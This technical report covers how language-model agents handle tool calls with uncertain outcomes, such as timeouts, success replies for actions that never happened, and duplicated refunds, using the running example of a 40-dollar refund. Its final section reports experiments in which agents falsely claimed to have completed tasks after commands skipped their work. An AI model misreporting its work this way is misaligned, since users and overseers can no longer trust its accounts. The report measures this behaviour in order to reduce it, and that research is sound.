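# Uncertain outcomes of agent tool calls: timeouts, false success replies and partial completion

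## Tool calls, replies, effects and traces

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries it out. The model writes a request such as "refund 40 dollars on this order", the software passes it to a payment service, and the service's reply goes back to the model, which writes the next request. Each request, together with any reply, is a *tool call*. Most tool calls have a clear outcome, but sometimes the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the reply is "success" although nothing happened, or a request to change a hundred records changes only sixty. The agent's log then doesn't match what happened in the outside system, and anyone who uses the log to judge what the agent did has to reason about events missing from it.

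A *tool* is a function that the model can request, such as one that issues a refund or searches a mailbox. The *service* is the system where the change happens, such as a payment processor, a mail server or a ticket database. The *harness* is the software around the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes it as the program that queries the model, runs the actions in its reply, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in an agent except the model.

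The harness also writes the *trace*, the ordered record of the agent's calls and their replies. People who test agents already have to distinguish the trace from what happened in the world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the transcript of a test run from its outcome in its engineering guidance. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

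### A refund of 40 dollars

One small case will serve throughout. A shop owes a customer 40 dollars on one order. Its agent must refund that sum exactly once and then email the customer. The trace reads:

| Step | Call | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund 40 dollars | timeout |
| 2 | refund 40 dollars | success |
| 3 | email the customer | success |

A timeout means that the harness received nothing within a set period and stopped waiting. The case also assumes that the refund tool pays out 40 dollars every time the service carries out a request, that the order was large enough for the service to accept a second refund, and that neither request carried an idempotency key. Such a key is an identifier by which the service could have recognised the second request as a repeat of the first. Real tools differ on all of these points. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a set of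 simulated services called LIMBO to test how agents recover from faults, and its refund tool is harmless to repeat.

Li gives a usable definition of "exactly once". For each effect that a task requires, let *x* be the number of matching effects that the services committed during the run, including any that the agent later undid, and let *ℓ* be the number still in place at the end. A run counts as an exactly-once success if every *ℓ* reaches the required number, no *x* exceeds it, and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. For the refund, both numbers must equal 1. If the agent pays twice and then recovers one payment, *ℓ* = 1 but *x* = 2, so the run fails even though the shop's balance is right.

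### The five moments of a write

A write is a call meant to change something, as opposed to a read, which only looks. A write looks like a single event in a log, but it comes apart into five moments:

1. **Request sent.** The harness hands the refund request to the network.
2. **Request accepted.** The service takes the request in and perhaps places it in a queue.
3. **Effect committed.** The refund enters the service's records and the shop's balance falls by 40 dollars.
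4. **Effect visible to reads.** A query about the order starts to show the refund.
5. **Reply received.** An answer reaches the harness.

The first four come in that order. The fifth can happen at almost any point after the first, because services differ in when they reply. Some reply after recording the change, and others reply as soon as they receive the request. According to Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, a recovery procedure has to know, among other facts about each service, whether a final response confirms that the attempt is settled or only that the request was received.

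The gap between acceptance and commit can be long. One fault in LIMBO makes a request take effect 90 simulated seconds after the harness sent it, and another draws the delay from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. Zhu and colleagues point out that some services check authority when they accept a request and others when they commit it. If an operator withdraws the agent's permission between acceptance and commit, the waiting refund remains valid at a service that checks only on acceptance. A service that checks at commit can still stop the refund, but only if it enforces the check, since nothing on the agent's side can recall a request that the service has accepted.

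The *visibility lag* is the time between commit and visibility. Li writes it as *λ*, and a read at time *t* reflects only the effects committed before *t* − *λ*. In LIMBO, the list of charges has no lag, the ticket search and the sent-mail folder lag by 120 seconds, and one social network's list of posts lags by 180 seconds. A second social network has no list of posts, so an agent that posts there never reaches the fourth moment.

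What counts as "committed" also depends on the system. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, note that booking a flight is a single operation for the caller but a workflow for the provider, with steps the caller cannot see. Similarly, after a payment service records a card refund, a bank still has to credit the customer. In the running example, "committed" means committed at the payment service.

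### What the trace contains

A trace holds the first and last of the five moments. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, stores a tool call as an identifier, a tool name and arguments, and the response as the same identifier with a result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking traces against rules, represents step *i* as a tuple (*n*, *a*, *r*, *i*) containing the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step's position. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools, adds a flag to the reply that is true if the call failed and false if it succeeded, with no value for "unknown". None of these formats has a field for acceptance, commit or visibility, so a trace shows them only if the tool includes them in its result.

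The refund trace covers three calls and therefore fifteen moments. It records five of them: three requests sent and two replies received. The timeout in step 1 was written by the harness, or a library inside it, when its own timer expired, and is not a reply from the payment service.

A return value is therefore a statement by one party at one time, and both the party and the time affect how much it is worth. The party may be the payment service, a gateway in front of it, or the caller's own software. If a service answers "success" on acceptance, the word describes a place in a queue. (Some success replies are plainly wrong, for reasons that a later section takes up.)

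Trofimov and Novikov have a notation that keeps the two kinds of fact apart. They write `attempt` for a try at an operation, `externalize` for an effect that it produces in the world, and `observe` for what the runtime (here, the harness) learns, which is one of *confirmed*, *failed* or *unknown*. An effect either occurred or did not. "Unknown" is a condition of the runtime and never of the effect. In these terms the refund trace becomes:

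```
attempt(a1, refund)
observe(a1, unknown)
attempt(a2, refund)
observe(a2, confirmed)
attempt(a3, email)
observe(a3, confirmed)
```

The `externalize` lines are missing because a trace cannot supply them. Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar history, in which an agent pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgement, and pays again. Their version includes both `externalize` lines, which show that the payment happened twice. Without them, the other lines would fit a single payment just as well.

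Researchers fill gaps in the trace with an *effect ledger*, a record of committed effects kept on the service's side. Li grades every run against such a ledger and the final state of the simulated services, without using a model as judge. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and other faults into an agent runtime and recorded the real effects in a database separate from the runtime's own log, so that an error in one would not be repeated in the other. Both could do this because they had built the services their agents called. A shop that uses someone else's payment service can see only the parts of that service's ledger that the provider exposes.

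### Five outcome states

Li gives the hidden fact about a request five possible values, and this set of *outcome states* covers most of what follows.

| Outcome state | What became of the request | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The service never carried it out. | The connection drops as a shopper presses "buy", and no order reaches the shop. |
| Committed | The service carried it out once. | A card payment goes through, whether or not the confirmation page loads. |
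| Late | The service carries it out after the caller has stopped waiting. | A transfer sits in a queue and goes through after the payer has given up and closed the app. |
| Partial | The service carried out some of it. | An office sends twenty invitations in one batch, and the system fails after ten. |
| Duplicated | The service carried it out more than once. | A mail server receives one message twice, and the customer gets two copies. |

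The caller cannot reliably infer these states from replies. In LIMBO, an absent, a committed and a late request can all produce the same timeout. The outcome is then *ambiguous*, meaning that the caller's observations fit more than one state. The duplicated case is worse in one respect, because the agent receives an ordinary success reply and has no reason to look further.

Unlike the other four, "late" is temporary. It ends when the waiting request takes effect, and any damage then depends on what the caller did in the meantime.

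An outcome state also belongs to one request, while "exactly once" is a requirement on the whole task. Suppose the payment service carried out the first refund, but the network lost the reply. The first and second requests are then both committed. Neither is duplicated, since the service carried out each one once, but the customer has 80 dollars. A checker that examined the calls one at a time could classify both correctly and still miss the error.

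### How a harness labels the end of a call

A harness has to give the model some result for every call, including calls that never ran. Joshi examined the code of their own desktop harness and found 21 distinct ways for a call to end, which fall into 13 classes. The table below merges the five kinds of refusal into one row. Its last column gives what each label indicates about whether an effect occurred.

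| Label | Cause | What it settles about an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The tool ran. | The tool ran and returned a result. |
| Failed | The tool ran and reported an error. | The tool ran; the effect is open. |
| Malformed call | The arguments were unreadable or the tool was unknown. | Nothing ran. |
| Refused (by a limit, an extension, the mode, a guard or a permission rule) | Some check blocked the call. | Nothing ran. |
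| Request closed unanswered | The approval request closed before anyone answered it. | Nothing ran. |
| Interrupted | A stop came before the call started, or aborted the tool. | Open: one label covers both cases. |
| Discarded | The harness is retrying the model reply that contained the call. | No write ran, since only reads may start early. |
| Not run, reply lost | The model's reply broke off before the call started. | Nothing ran. |
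| Unknown after a crash | The process died before it wrote the result. | Open, and the label admits it. |

Eight of the 13 classes mean that the tool never started, and the harness's record is reliable for these because the harness itself made that decision. It cannot observe what a tool does after starting. Only the last class explicitly marks the outcome as uncertain, and it covers a crash of the harness's own process. No class covers a service that doesn't reply. If a refund tool timed out waiting for a reply, it would presumably return an error text, and the call would count as "failed", which a model could easily read as "no refund".

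The crash label depends on the order in which the harness writes its log. Joshi's harness logs any call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it. After a crash, a logged call without a result may have run, so the harness inserts a stand-in result warning the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the call. Joshi tested this by killing the harness four seconds into a 30-second command and resuming the session, and the model received the warning in all three runs. The label is cautious, because a call that had not started before the crash also gets it.

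Other labels were wrong. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds, the harness immediately recorded it as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three runs. In a single test, the harness recorded a command with a three-second limit as timed out, but that command also finished. This evidence comes from one private harness, which its own builder tested with a scripted stand-in for the model, so it does not show how common such errors are. It does show that a harness can record a false outcome even for local commands that it started itself, with no remote service involved.

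### Rules over traces

A *temporal property* of a trace is a rule about which events occur and in what order. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying agents, gives the example that no data access may occur while the agent is unauthenticated. Elkoussy and Perez write "every search is eventually followed by a citation" as G(search → F cite), where G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one". A *verdict* is a checker's answer on whether a trace satisfies such a property. Verdicts in Elkoussy and Perez's framework are true or false, and this report also uses "unknown".

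For the shop, the property requires exactly one refund of 40 dollars, followed by the email. A checker that counts refund calls in the trace finds two, while one that counts success replies to those calls finds one. The property concerns how many refunds the payment service committed, and the trace is consistent with either one or two, so the verdict depends on how the checker treats the timeout in step 1.

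## Why a timeout does not show whether a request took effect

Several different events could have caused the timeout in step 1. The table lists a possible failure at each point along the refund request's path, starting from the harness.

| Point of failure | What becomes of the refund | Outcome state |
|---|---|---|
| The network loses the request. | The payment service never hears of it. | Absent |
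| The service crashes after receiving the request but before recording anything. | Nobody pays, unless a stored queue survives the crash. | Absent or late |
| The request sits in a queue, or a slow service is still working on it. | The customer gets 40 dollars after the harness has given up. | Late |
| The service crashes after the commit but before replying. | The customer has 40 dollars. | Committed |
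| The network loses the reply. | The customer has 40 dollars. | Committed |
| The reply arrives after the timer has run out. | The customer has 40 dollars. | Committed |

The harness can write the same line in all six cases. A crash sometimes breaks the connection, and the caller then gets an error message instead of silence, but that message has the same range of possible explanations. The last three rows are *lost acknowledgements*, in which the effect is in place but the caller has received no confirmation. The third row is a *late commit*, in which the effect does not exist yet when the caller starts checking for it.

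If the harness cannot look up the service's address, or the service's machine refuses the connection, the request was never sent and so had no effect. Once the harness has sent the request, a failure no longer guarantees that nothing happened.

An error reply can be as uninformative as a timeout. A typical server returns HTTP 500, the generic code for a server error, whenever its code fails, even if it has already changed the database. This can happen even though the HTTP standard defines a 500 as an unexpected condition that kept the server from fulfilling the request. Suppose the payment service records the refund and then crashes while composing the receipt. A general error handler catches the failure and returns a 500, but the refund stands. Li built two versions of this case into LIMBO, one with the error before the commit and one with it after. The replies are byte-for-byte identical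 and the simulated clock advances equally in both, so the agent can't distinguish them by content or timing.

In LIMBO, some other errors always mean that the service did not execute the call: a 503 ("temporarily unavailable"), a 429 ("too many requests") and a 400 ("malformed request"). In real deployments, a gateway in front of a service can return a 503 because its connection to the service broke after it had forwarded the request, so the caller needs to know which component produced the code before relying on it.

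### More acknowledgements do not help

Adding more confirmation messages never makes both sides sure. The service can confirm the refund and the shop can confirm the confirmation, but the exchange has no end. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber showed why in 1975, using two groups of gangsters, and Gray retold the story with generals in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978). Two armies are camped on either side of an enemy. An army that attacks alone loses, so both must attack or neither. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. *Two Generals and Time Machines*, an online guide to the problem, gives a formal model and an impossibility proof.

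The proof is by contradiction. If some plan guaranteed agreement, then among its runs that end in an attack, there would be one with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message delivered in that run hears nothing afterwards, so the sender attacks whether or not the message arrives. If the enemy captured that messenger and all later ones, the sender would still attack, and so would the other general, because the plan guarantees agreement. This attack would have one delivered message fewer, which contradicts the choice of run. The argument requires at least one delivered message, but a run with none could not end in an attack, because generals who have heard nothing from each other have no agreed time to attack.

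Two Generals explains why no system can rule out unanswered requests. People often cite it as the reason agents duplicate payments, but it doesn't explain why a careful agent might fail to recover from an unanswered request. The generals need mutual certainty, while the shop only needs to find out whether the customer received the 40-dollar refund. The payment service doesn't need to know that the shop found out. If the network delivers a message now and then, and repeats are harmless, the shop can keep asking until an answer gets through. Recovery might fail because repeating the refund pays the customer again, and the original request may still be on its way.

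### What a remote call can guarantee

Programmers ran into both facts when they began to make calls to other machines look like ordinary function calls. A *remote procedure call* sends the arguments over the network, waits, and returns the result as if the function had run locally. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Remote Procedure Call* (1981), compared the guarantees such a call might offer.

Under *exactly-once* semantics, the procedure runs once and the caller gets its result. Nelson could achieve this for remote calls only if nothing crashed. Under *at-least-once* semantics, the caller re-sends the request until a reply arrives. The reply shows that the procedure ran, but the caller doesn't learn how many times, or which run produced the result. Under *at-most-once* semantics, which Nelson says the computer scientist Barbara Liskov later preferred, the procedure never runs more than once, but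 it may not run at all.

Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes a working system at Xerox. Lecture slides from the University of Washington classify the system as at-most-once. If a call returns, the server has invoked the procedure exactly once. If the caller gets an exception instead, the server has invoked it either once or not at all. The caller does not learn which, or whether the server crashed or the network broke.

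To prevent repeats, the system gives every call an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The server keeps the latest sequence number for each calling process and discards any call packet whose number is not higher. The underlying software can therefore re-send a lost packet any number of times without running the procedure twice.

This protection covers only one call. If a program catches the exception and requests the refund again, the new call gets a new number and the server runs it. Such a system would treat steps 1 and 2 of the refund trace as two legitimate calls. The guarantee also applies to starting the procedure, not finishing it, so a server that crashes halfway through has still invoked it once.

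Birrell and Nelson deliberately left out timeouts because local calls have none. Their caller sends probe packets at growing intervals and keeps waiting as long as the server's communication software acknowledges them, however long the work takes. This would be unacceptable in most agent harnesses, since one stuck service would hang the whole task. But a harness that stops waiting after a set time also abandons services that are still making progress. The caller therefore causes some late commits by giving up on a working service, although a network break in the middle of a long call can also cause them.

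The same literature describes a problem related to late commits. An *orphan* is a remote call that keeps running after the machine that started it has crashed. Nelson proposed that the crashed machine, after restarting, find and kill its orphans before repeating any call. This is feasible when one organisation controls all the machines, but a shop cannot find and cancel requests in a payment provider's queue.

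### Why a better network would not help either

Even if the network delivered every message, a sender could not tell from delivery alone whether its request took effect. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the standard argument, using the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The ARPANET returned a small packet to the sender each time it delivered a message, but applications found little use for these packets because plenty can go wrong between delivery and action. The sender needs to know whether the target application acted on the message, and only that application can report this.

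The same reasoning applies to duplicates. A network can recognise and drop a packet that it has repeated, but when an application retries, the retry looks like a new message to every layer below. Saltzer and colleagues mention a user who gets no response from a time-sharing computer and starts a second login. They also point out that an apparent crash at the other end may be only a lost or long-delayed acknowledgement, in which case the retried request is a duplicate that only the application can detect. In the refund case, the two requests have the same amount and order number, but a customer can be owed 40 dollars twice for the same order. Without an identifier from the shop, even the payment service can't be sure that the second request is a repeat.

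"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes an intermediate arrangement, in which the receiving machine takes responsibility for a request as soon as it accepts delivery. A service comes close to this if it writes every accepted request to durable storage and processes any unfinished ones after a crash. An "accepted" reply from such a service is much stronger evidence that the request will be carried out than the same reply from a service that can lose requests. It is still not a guarantee if the application can refuse the action later, for instance because someone has closed the customer's account.

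For copying files, Saltzer and colleagues recommend a check at the end of the transfer. The receiving computer reads the new file back from disk and returns a checksum, and if this doesn't match the original's, the transfer starts again. A careful agent tries to recover from a timeout in the same way, by reading back the result and then retrying. This works well for files partly because copying a file twice does no harm.

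### Observation equivalence

Li gives a definition of what it means for a caller to be unable to tell two cases apart. Let *s* and *s*′ be outcome states of a request, and *o* the response that the caller observes. The states are *observation-equivalent* for *o* if two conditions hold:

- *P*(*o* | *s*) = *P*(*o* | *s*′), so the response is equally probable in both states.
- Every read that the caller makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both.

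Under the first condition, the response does not change the odds that the write committed. A caller who thought "absent" and "committed" equally likely before the timeout should still think so afterwards. Li's simulator meets this condition by construction. Li also checked for leaks by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had committed. The agents took the same kind of first action in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% of pairs in which both runs used an identical world, so the hidden difference had no detectable influence.

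Outside a simulator, the equality will rarely be exact. If a payment service is slow mainly at busy hours but eventually finishes nearly every request, a timeout is stronger evidence for "committed" or "late" than for "absent". Someone who knows the service well can use this to make a better guess, but the timeout remains ambiguous as long as each state has some chance of producing it.

The second condition separates lost acknowledgements from late commits. After a lost acknowledgement, the refund is already in the service's records, so it looks the same as "absent" to the caller for no longer than the visibility lag. If reads have no lag, the caller's first query shows the refund. After a late commit, queries come back empty, as they would if the request had vanished, until the request has taken effect and the lag has passed.

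### No policy based on observation alone is exactly-once

From this Li derives an impossibility result. It concerns a write that accepts no idempotency key, has an additional effect each time the service executes it, and times out at time *t*₀. There are two possible cases: the service never executes the request, or it executes the request late, at *t*₀ + *δ*. A *recovery policy* is any rule for choosing the next action from what the caller has observed. By Li's Proposition 1, if a policy is certain to complete the task within time *T* in the first case, it is certain to produce a duplicate in the second for every *δ* > *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the visibility lag.

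The proof has three steps:

1. In the world where the request vanished, the task gets done only if the policy sends the request again. It must do so at some time *t*ᵣ no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the late world, no read can show the original until *t*₀ + *δ* + *λ*. Up to *t*ᵣ, the caller therefore sees the same things in both worlds. Since the policy acts only on what the caller sees, it sends the request again in the late world too.
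3. The original then takes effect as well, and the service has executed the write twice.

Suppose the shop's agent checks the list of refunds and, if the refund is not there, retries 60 seconds after the timeout. The original request takes effect at 90 seconds, and reads have no lag. Then *T* = 60, *δ* = 90 and *λ* = 0.

| Seconds after the timeout | The request vanished | The request is late |
|---|---|---|
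| 59 | The list shows no refund. | The list shows no refund. |
| 60 | The agent retries, and the service pays 40 dollars. | The agent retries, and the service pays 40 dollars. |
| 90 | Nothing happens. | The original takes effect, and the service pays another 40 dollars. |
| Total paid | 40 dollars | 80 dollars |

By the usual standards, the agent acted correctly. It checked before retrying, and the check was accurate, but it could not tell which column described its situation. A policy of never retrying would give the correct total in the right-hand column but leave the customer with nothing in the left-hand one.

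Randomizing the decision to retry doesn't help. By the same argument, a policy that retries within *T* with probability *p* in one world does so with the same probability in the other. It leaves the refund unpaid by the deadline with probability 1 − *p* if the request vanished, and pays twice with probability at least *p* if the request was late. These two failure probabilities add up to at least 1, so a different policy can at best move the risk from one world to the other.

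### A weaker condition is enough

Li's condition, *δ* > *T* + *λ*, is stronger than the proof requires. Step 2 needs only that the retry comes before a read could show the original, which holds whenever *δ* + *λ* ≥ *T*. With no lag, the two conditions differ only when *δ* = *T*, but the gap between them grows with the lag.

Suppose the agent is emailing the customer instead of issuing a refund, and the sent-mail folder lags by 120 seconds, as it does in LIMBO. The agent again retries after 60 seconds, and the original again goes out at 90. Li's condition requires a delay above 180 seconds, so the proposition as stated does not cover this case. Yet the customer gets two emails, because the folder can't show the original until second 210, long after the retry. A longer lag hides the original for longer and so enlarges the set of delays that defeat the policy, whereas under Li's condition it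 shrinks that set.

Li's proposition is still true as stated, and the weaker condition extends it to more cases. The condition can't be weakened further, because if *δ* + *λ* is smaller than *T*, a policy can wait until time *T*, read, find the original and leave it alone. The weaker condition also covers lost acknowledgements on services with slow reads, where the effect occurred before the timeout but a query does not show it yet.

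In the proposition, *δ* starts at the timeout, whereas the 90 seconds for late commits in the LIMBO benchmark start when the request is sent. With a 30-second timeout, *δ* in LIMBO would be 60 seconds.

The result depends on its assumptions, and relaxing any of them may let the agent avoid the problem. If the service has a status page that lists waiting requests, a read can distinguish the two worlds before the original commits. If the service lets the caller cancel the original and confirms the cancellation, a retry is safe. A conditional request such as "refund 40 dollars if this order has no refund yet" also makes a retry safe, because whichever copy arrives second does nothing. An idempotency key works similarly, since the service then treats the original and the retry as one request. The service has to provide these features, and an agent cannot make up for their absence by being careful.

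### What a known bound would change

The agent's other option is to wait before checking, provided that it knows how long. If the service guarantees that it executes a request within some time *Δ* after the timeout or never, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ*, read, and retry only if it finds nothing. By then, any request that executed late is visible, so an empty result means "absent". For the refund, with *Δ* = 90 seconds and no lag, the wait is a minute and a half per ambiguous call. For the email, it is three and a half minutes.

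Few services document such a bound, Li notes, and none of the tools in LIMBO does. Li doesn't explain why, but older work on remote calls suggests some reasons. Nelson distinguished short communication outages, which last from milliseconds to minutes, from breakdowns, which last from seconds to weeks. The simplest way to handle a breakdown is to hold the messages and send them when the link returns. A provider that does this can state a useful bound only if it also discards requests that have waited too long. And a payment may pass through a gateway, a queue and a bank run by three different companies, each of which can state a bound only for its own part.

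Birrell and Nelson assumed a limit on how long a repeated packet could stay in transit. Their server discards an idle caller's sequence number after that time, and they suggest waiting five minutes. They could estimate the limit because they were working with Xerox's own research network.

A service could set a bound instead of estimating one. It would attach an expiry time to each request and check it at the moment of commit, refusing any request that had expired. Checking only on acceptance would be too early, because a request could expire between acceptance and commit, just as a permission could be withdrawn in that time. One of Nelson's schemes for dealing with orphans uses expiry, and it places requirements on the machines' clocks.

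Without a guaranteed maximum delay, the agent has to assume one, and it will sometimes be wrong. LIMBO's variable delays, which can reach two hours, are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 13% of them exceed an hour. An agent that waited an hour after sending each request whose outcome was uncertain would still not wait long enough for those, and most users would give up well before the hour ended.

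### Databases that report an unknown commit

Several databases report this situation separately so that programmers don't mistake it for failure. In Couchbase, a document database, the client library raises a "transaction commit ambiguous" error when a transaction times out before the library can establish whether the commit went through. A transaction that definitely failed produces a different error. Couchbase's documentation says this ambiguity is unavoidable in a distributed system and gives the example of a network that goes down just after the application sends an operation.

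Aerospike, a key-value database, attaches a yes-or-no flag named "in doubt" to its errors. If the flag is set, the write may have completed despite the error. The client library can determine this largely from whether it sent the command. A write is in doubt if the library sent the command and then timed out, but not if it never sent the command. The same distinction separates a timeout from a refused connection in the refund case, and recording it takes the library almost no extra work.

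Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on many machines, offers conditional writes such as "insert this row if it does not exist". The machines first agree on the change and then apply it. A timeout error identifies the type of write that was under way, which shows the stage the request had reached. If the machines were still agreeing on the change, the client can't know whether the write will stand. If they were applying a change they had already agreed on, the write has gone through and will become visible.

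Version 5 of Cassandra's client protocol adds an error for conditional writes that were only partly completed because they conflicted with others. According to the protocol's specification, a later conditional write or a later read of the strictest kind may complete the operation. A client that uses such a read to check whether its write took effect can therefore cause it to take effect. The write can commit late, with no fixed delay, because the timing depends on when a client next reads or writes the row.

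These signals reach an agent only if the tool passes them on. Suppose a tool catches an Aerospike error with the in-doubt flag set and returns the text "write failed" with the Model Context Protocol's error flag set. The database client correctly reported that the outcome was unknown, but the model receives a definite failure. A retry is then the natural next step, and nothing in the trace shows that the first write may have taken effect.

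## Success replies for actions that did not happen as reported

The "success" reply at the end of step 2 of the refund trace could be wrong or incomplete in at least six ways. The payment service may only have queued the refund, or it may have refused it in a reply with a success status code. The program behind the refund tool may have skipped the payment. The payment service may have ignored an argument it didn't recognise. It may have recorded the refund and then lost the record in a crash. Or it may have paid, reported the payment correctly, and paid again.

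*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false return* for a call that ends with a success code although the requested action never happened. Not all six cases fit this definition, although the trace contains the same word in each. A queued refund may still go through, the reply about the lost record was accurate when it was sent, and a second payment doesn't make the report of the first one false.

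### Acceptance reported as completion

HTTP attaches a three-digit status code to every reply, and codes from 200 to 299 count as successes. Under RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, all of these codes mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request. A 204 also means that the server has applied the action, and a 201 means that it has created something new. But a server that returns a 202 hasn't finished processing the request, and may still refuse it when processing takes place. RFC 9110 calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal" and gives the example of a batch process that runs once a day.

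HTTP cannot send a second status code when the work ends, so a 202 reply should point to a status monitor where the caller can check the outcome of the request. The web guide *202 Accepted* gives an example reply that links to a status page for one batch.

Suppose the payment service answers step 2 with a 202 and such a link. The refund tool checks only that the code begins with a 2, discards the link and returns "success". The agent emails the customer. When the batch runs that night, the service finds that the customer's account is closed and rejects the refund. The service's reply was accurate, but the tool introduced an error by turning "accepted" into "success". The Model Context Protocol's error flag can't distinguish the two, so a careful tool author would have to state the difference in the text of the result.

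### An error inside a successful reply

Under RFC 9110, the body of a 200 reply to a POST request (the usual method for asking a service to do something) contains the status of the action or its results. The 200 code may therefore describe the exchange of messages, while the body describes the action. For example, if a payment service returns a 200 with the body "refund declined", a tool that checks only the code reports a success.

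A shell command can also report success when part of it failed. Each program ends with an *exit status*, which is 0 for success and any other number for failure. When one program's output is piped into another, the shell normally returns only the last program's exit status. Yang and colleagues re-ran commands from public agent runs and found six that printed a failure while a pipe hid the failing exit status.

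In these cases, the trace can contain evidence of the error if the harness stores the whole response body or output. A checker can look for it there, but it has to know how each service reports errors.

### A program that skips its action and exits with status 0

The command `rm -i` asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. Many harnesses close a program's input because no person is there to type. When `rm -i` tries to read an answer, it reaches the end of the input, takes its default of keeping the file, and exits with status 0. An agent that requested the deletion sees a success code and perhaps an unanswered question in the output.

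Yang and colleagues distinguish three views of such a call: what the process does, what the harness records, and what the agent reports. A false return is a mismatch between the first two. They call it a *false success* when an agent claims to have completed a task that then fails verification. A false return can lead to a false success, but the agent can avoid this by checking the files.

To measure false returns, they built Litmus, a catalogue of 158 command invocations, drawn from 77 programs, that prompt for input. The prompts include confirmations, password requests, menus and text editors. They ran each invocation three times with closed input, three times with an open pipe that nobody wrote to, and, on systems that offered one, three times with a terminal that nobody typed in. After each run, they checked separately whether the requested action had happened. The counts differ between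 columns mainly because the 33 Windows invocations were not run with a terminal.

| Outcome | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until something stops it | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Returns an error | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Skips the action and returns status 0 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completes normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, 18 of 156 invocations (11.5%) were false returns, meaning that they reported success but skipped the action. For example, `docker system prune`, which clears unused data, removed nothing, and `find -ok` skipped every file. Ten of the 18 were confirmations and five were menus, while none of the password prompts failed in this way. The 81 errors are comparatively harmless because the agent can see that something went wrong. Of the 61 invocations that ended without an error or a hang,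 18 (about 30%) had skipped the action, which is the relevant rate for someone who sees a success code in a log. That rate applies only to commands that prompt for input.

The 12 invocations that acted without confirmation are a related problem. `ssh-keygen`, for example, wrote a key with an empty passphrase, whereas a person asked for a passphrase might have set one.

### How harnesses launch commands

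Whether a program gets closed input depends on the harness. Yang and colleagues tested eight on Linux, using a scripted stand-in for the model.

| Harness | Input when the harness runs in a terminal | What happens at the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | The command moves to the background after 120 seconds |
| Codex CLI | Closed | The tool call returns after 10 seconds |
| Gemini CLI | A terminal of its own | The harness asks the command to stop after 300 idle seconds |
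| OpenCode | Closed | The harness asks the command to stop after 120 seconds |
| mini-SWE-agent | The user's terminal | The harness kills the command after 30 seconds |
| Goose | Closed, with the user's terminal attached | No limit |
| Aider | A terminal of its own | No limit |
| Terminus 2 | A shared terminal session | No limit |

When no terminal is attached, as on a server, all of the eight except Terminus 2 close the input of an ordinary command. Claude Code sets `git`'s editor to a command that accepts any text unchanged, so an interactive history edit squashed a commit and returned status 0 without anyone confirming it.

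A reply that a command has started in the background resembles an HTTP 202 response, since it reports only the start. In Claude Code, a sub-agent launched a background command that needed 150 seconds to finish. The command stopped within six seconds, when the sub-agent returned, and the harness gave no notice.

It is less clear how often agents get false returns in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues examined 91,469 tool calls from six developers' logs and 89,047 public agent runs. In the public runs, they found 1,345 calls that waited for input, including 339 that stopped at one tool's question about downloading a package manager. Waiting calls are easy to find because they don't return, but skipped actions are harder to find because they look like finished ones. The closest estimate comes from re-running 123 of the waiting calls, of which 70 waited again. All 70 ended when the input was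 closed, and 41 returned status 0, but 12 of those 41 had not done the command's work.

### Reporting the question to the agent

The simplest fix would be to predict which commands prompt for input and give them the right options in advance. To test this, Yang and colleagues collected 4,855 commands in a dataset called WaitAtlas. On programs that were not in the training data, their best predictor reached an average precision of only 0.477 for waits on a pipe and 0.395 for waits on a terminal (1 would be perfect).

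Their own tool, Receipt, detects a program's question while the program is running. It keeps the input open so that the program waits instead of taking a default. Ten times a second, it checks through the operating system what each part of the program is waiting for. Receipt confirms a wait if the program is trying to read input that the harness controls, nothing else (such as a network connection) could wake it, and it prints nothing and uses almost no processor time for one second. Receipt then stops the program and reports to the agent which program was waiting, the last line of its output and whether Receipt ended it. The report also marks earlier effects as unverified, because the program may have done part of its work before asking. Receipt reported 102 of 120 waits on Linux and raised no false alarms on 119 control commands.

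Yang and colleagues measured the effect on agents with Tripwire, a set of 25 task pairs. The two tasks in a pair differ only in whether a question guards the requested action, and a script hidden from the agent checks the final state. In the main experiment, five models attempted 15 of the guarded tasks three times each, giving 225 runs per condition. The agents falsely claimed success in 34 runs with closed input, 28 with a plain terminal and 9 with Receipt. Verified successes rose from 153 with closed input to 176 with Receipt.

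Much of the gain came from the content of the report. When the same detector stopped the program but returned only a one-line notice, the agents made 20 false claims. The Receipt runs used 7.9 million tokens, more than the 4.4 million for closed input but fewer than the 10.4 million for a plain terminal.

In a persistent terminal, keystrokes that the agent has already scheduled can also answer a question it hasn't seen. In one task, a migration script took a `cd` command queued by Terminus 2 as the answer to its question and rebuilt the database. Receipt holds such keystrokes until the agent has read the question. Terminus 2 completed all 25 guarded tasks with Receipt and 17 without it.

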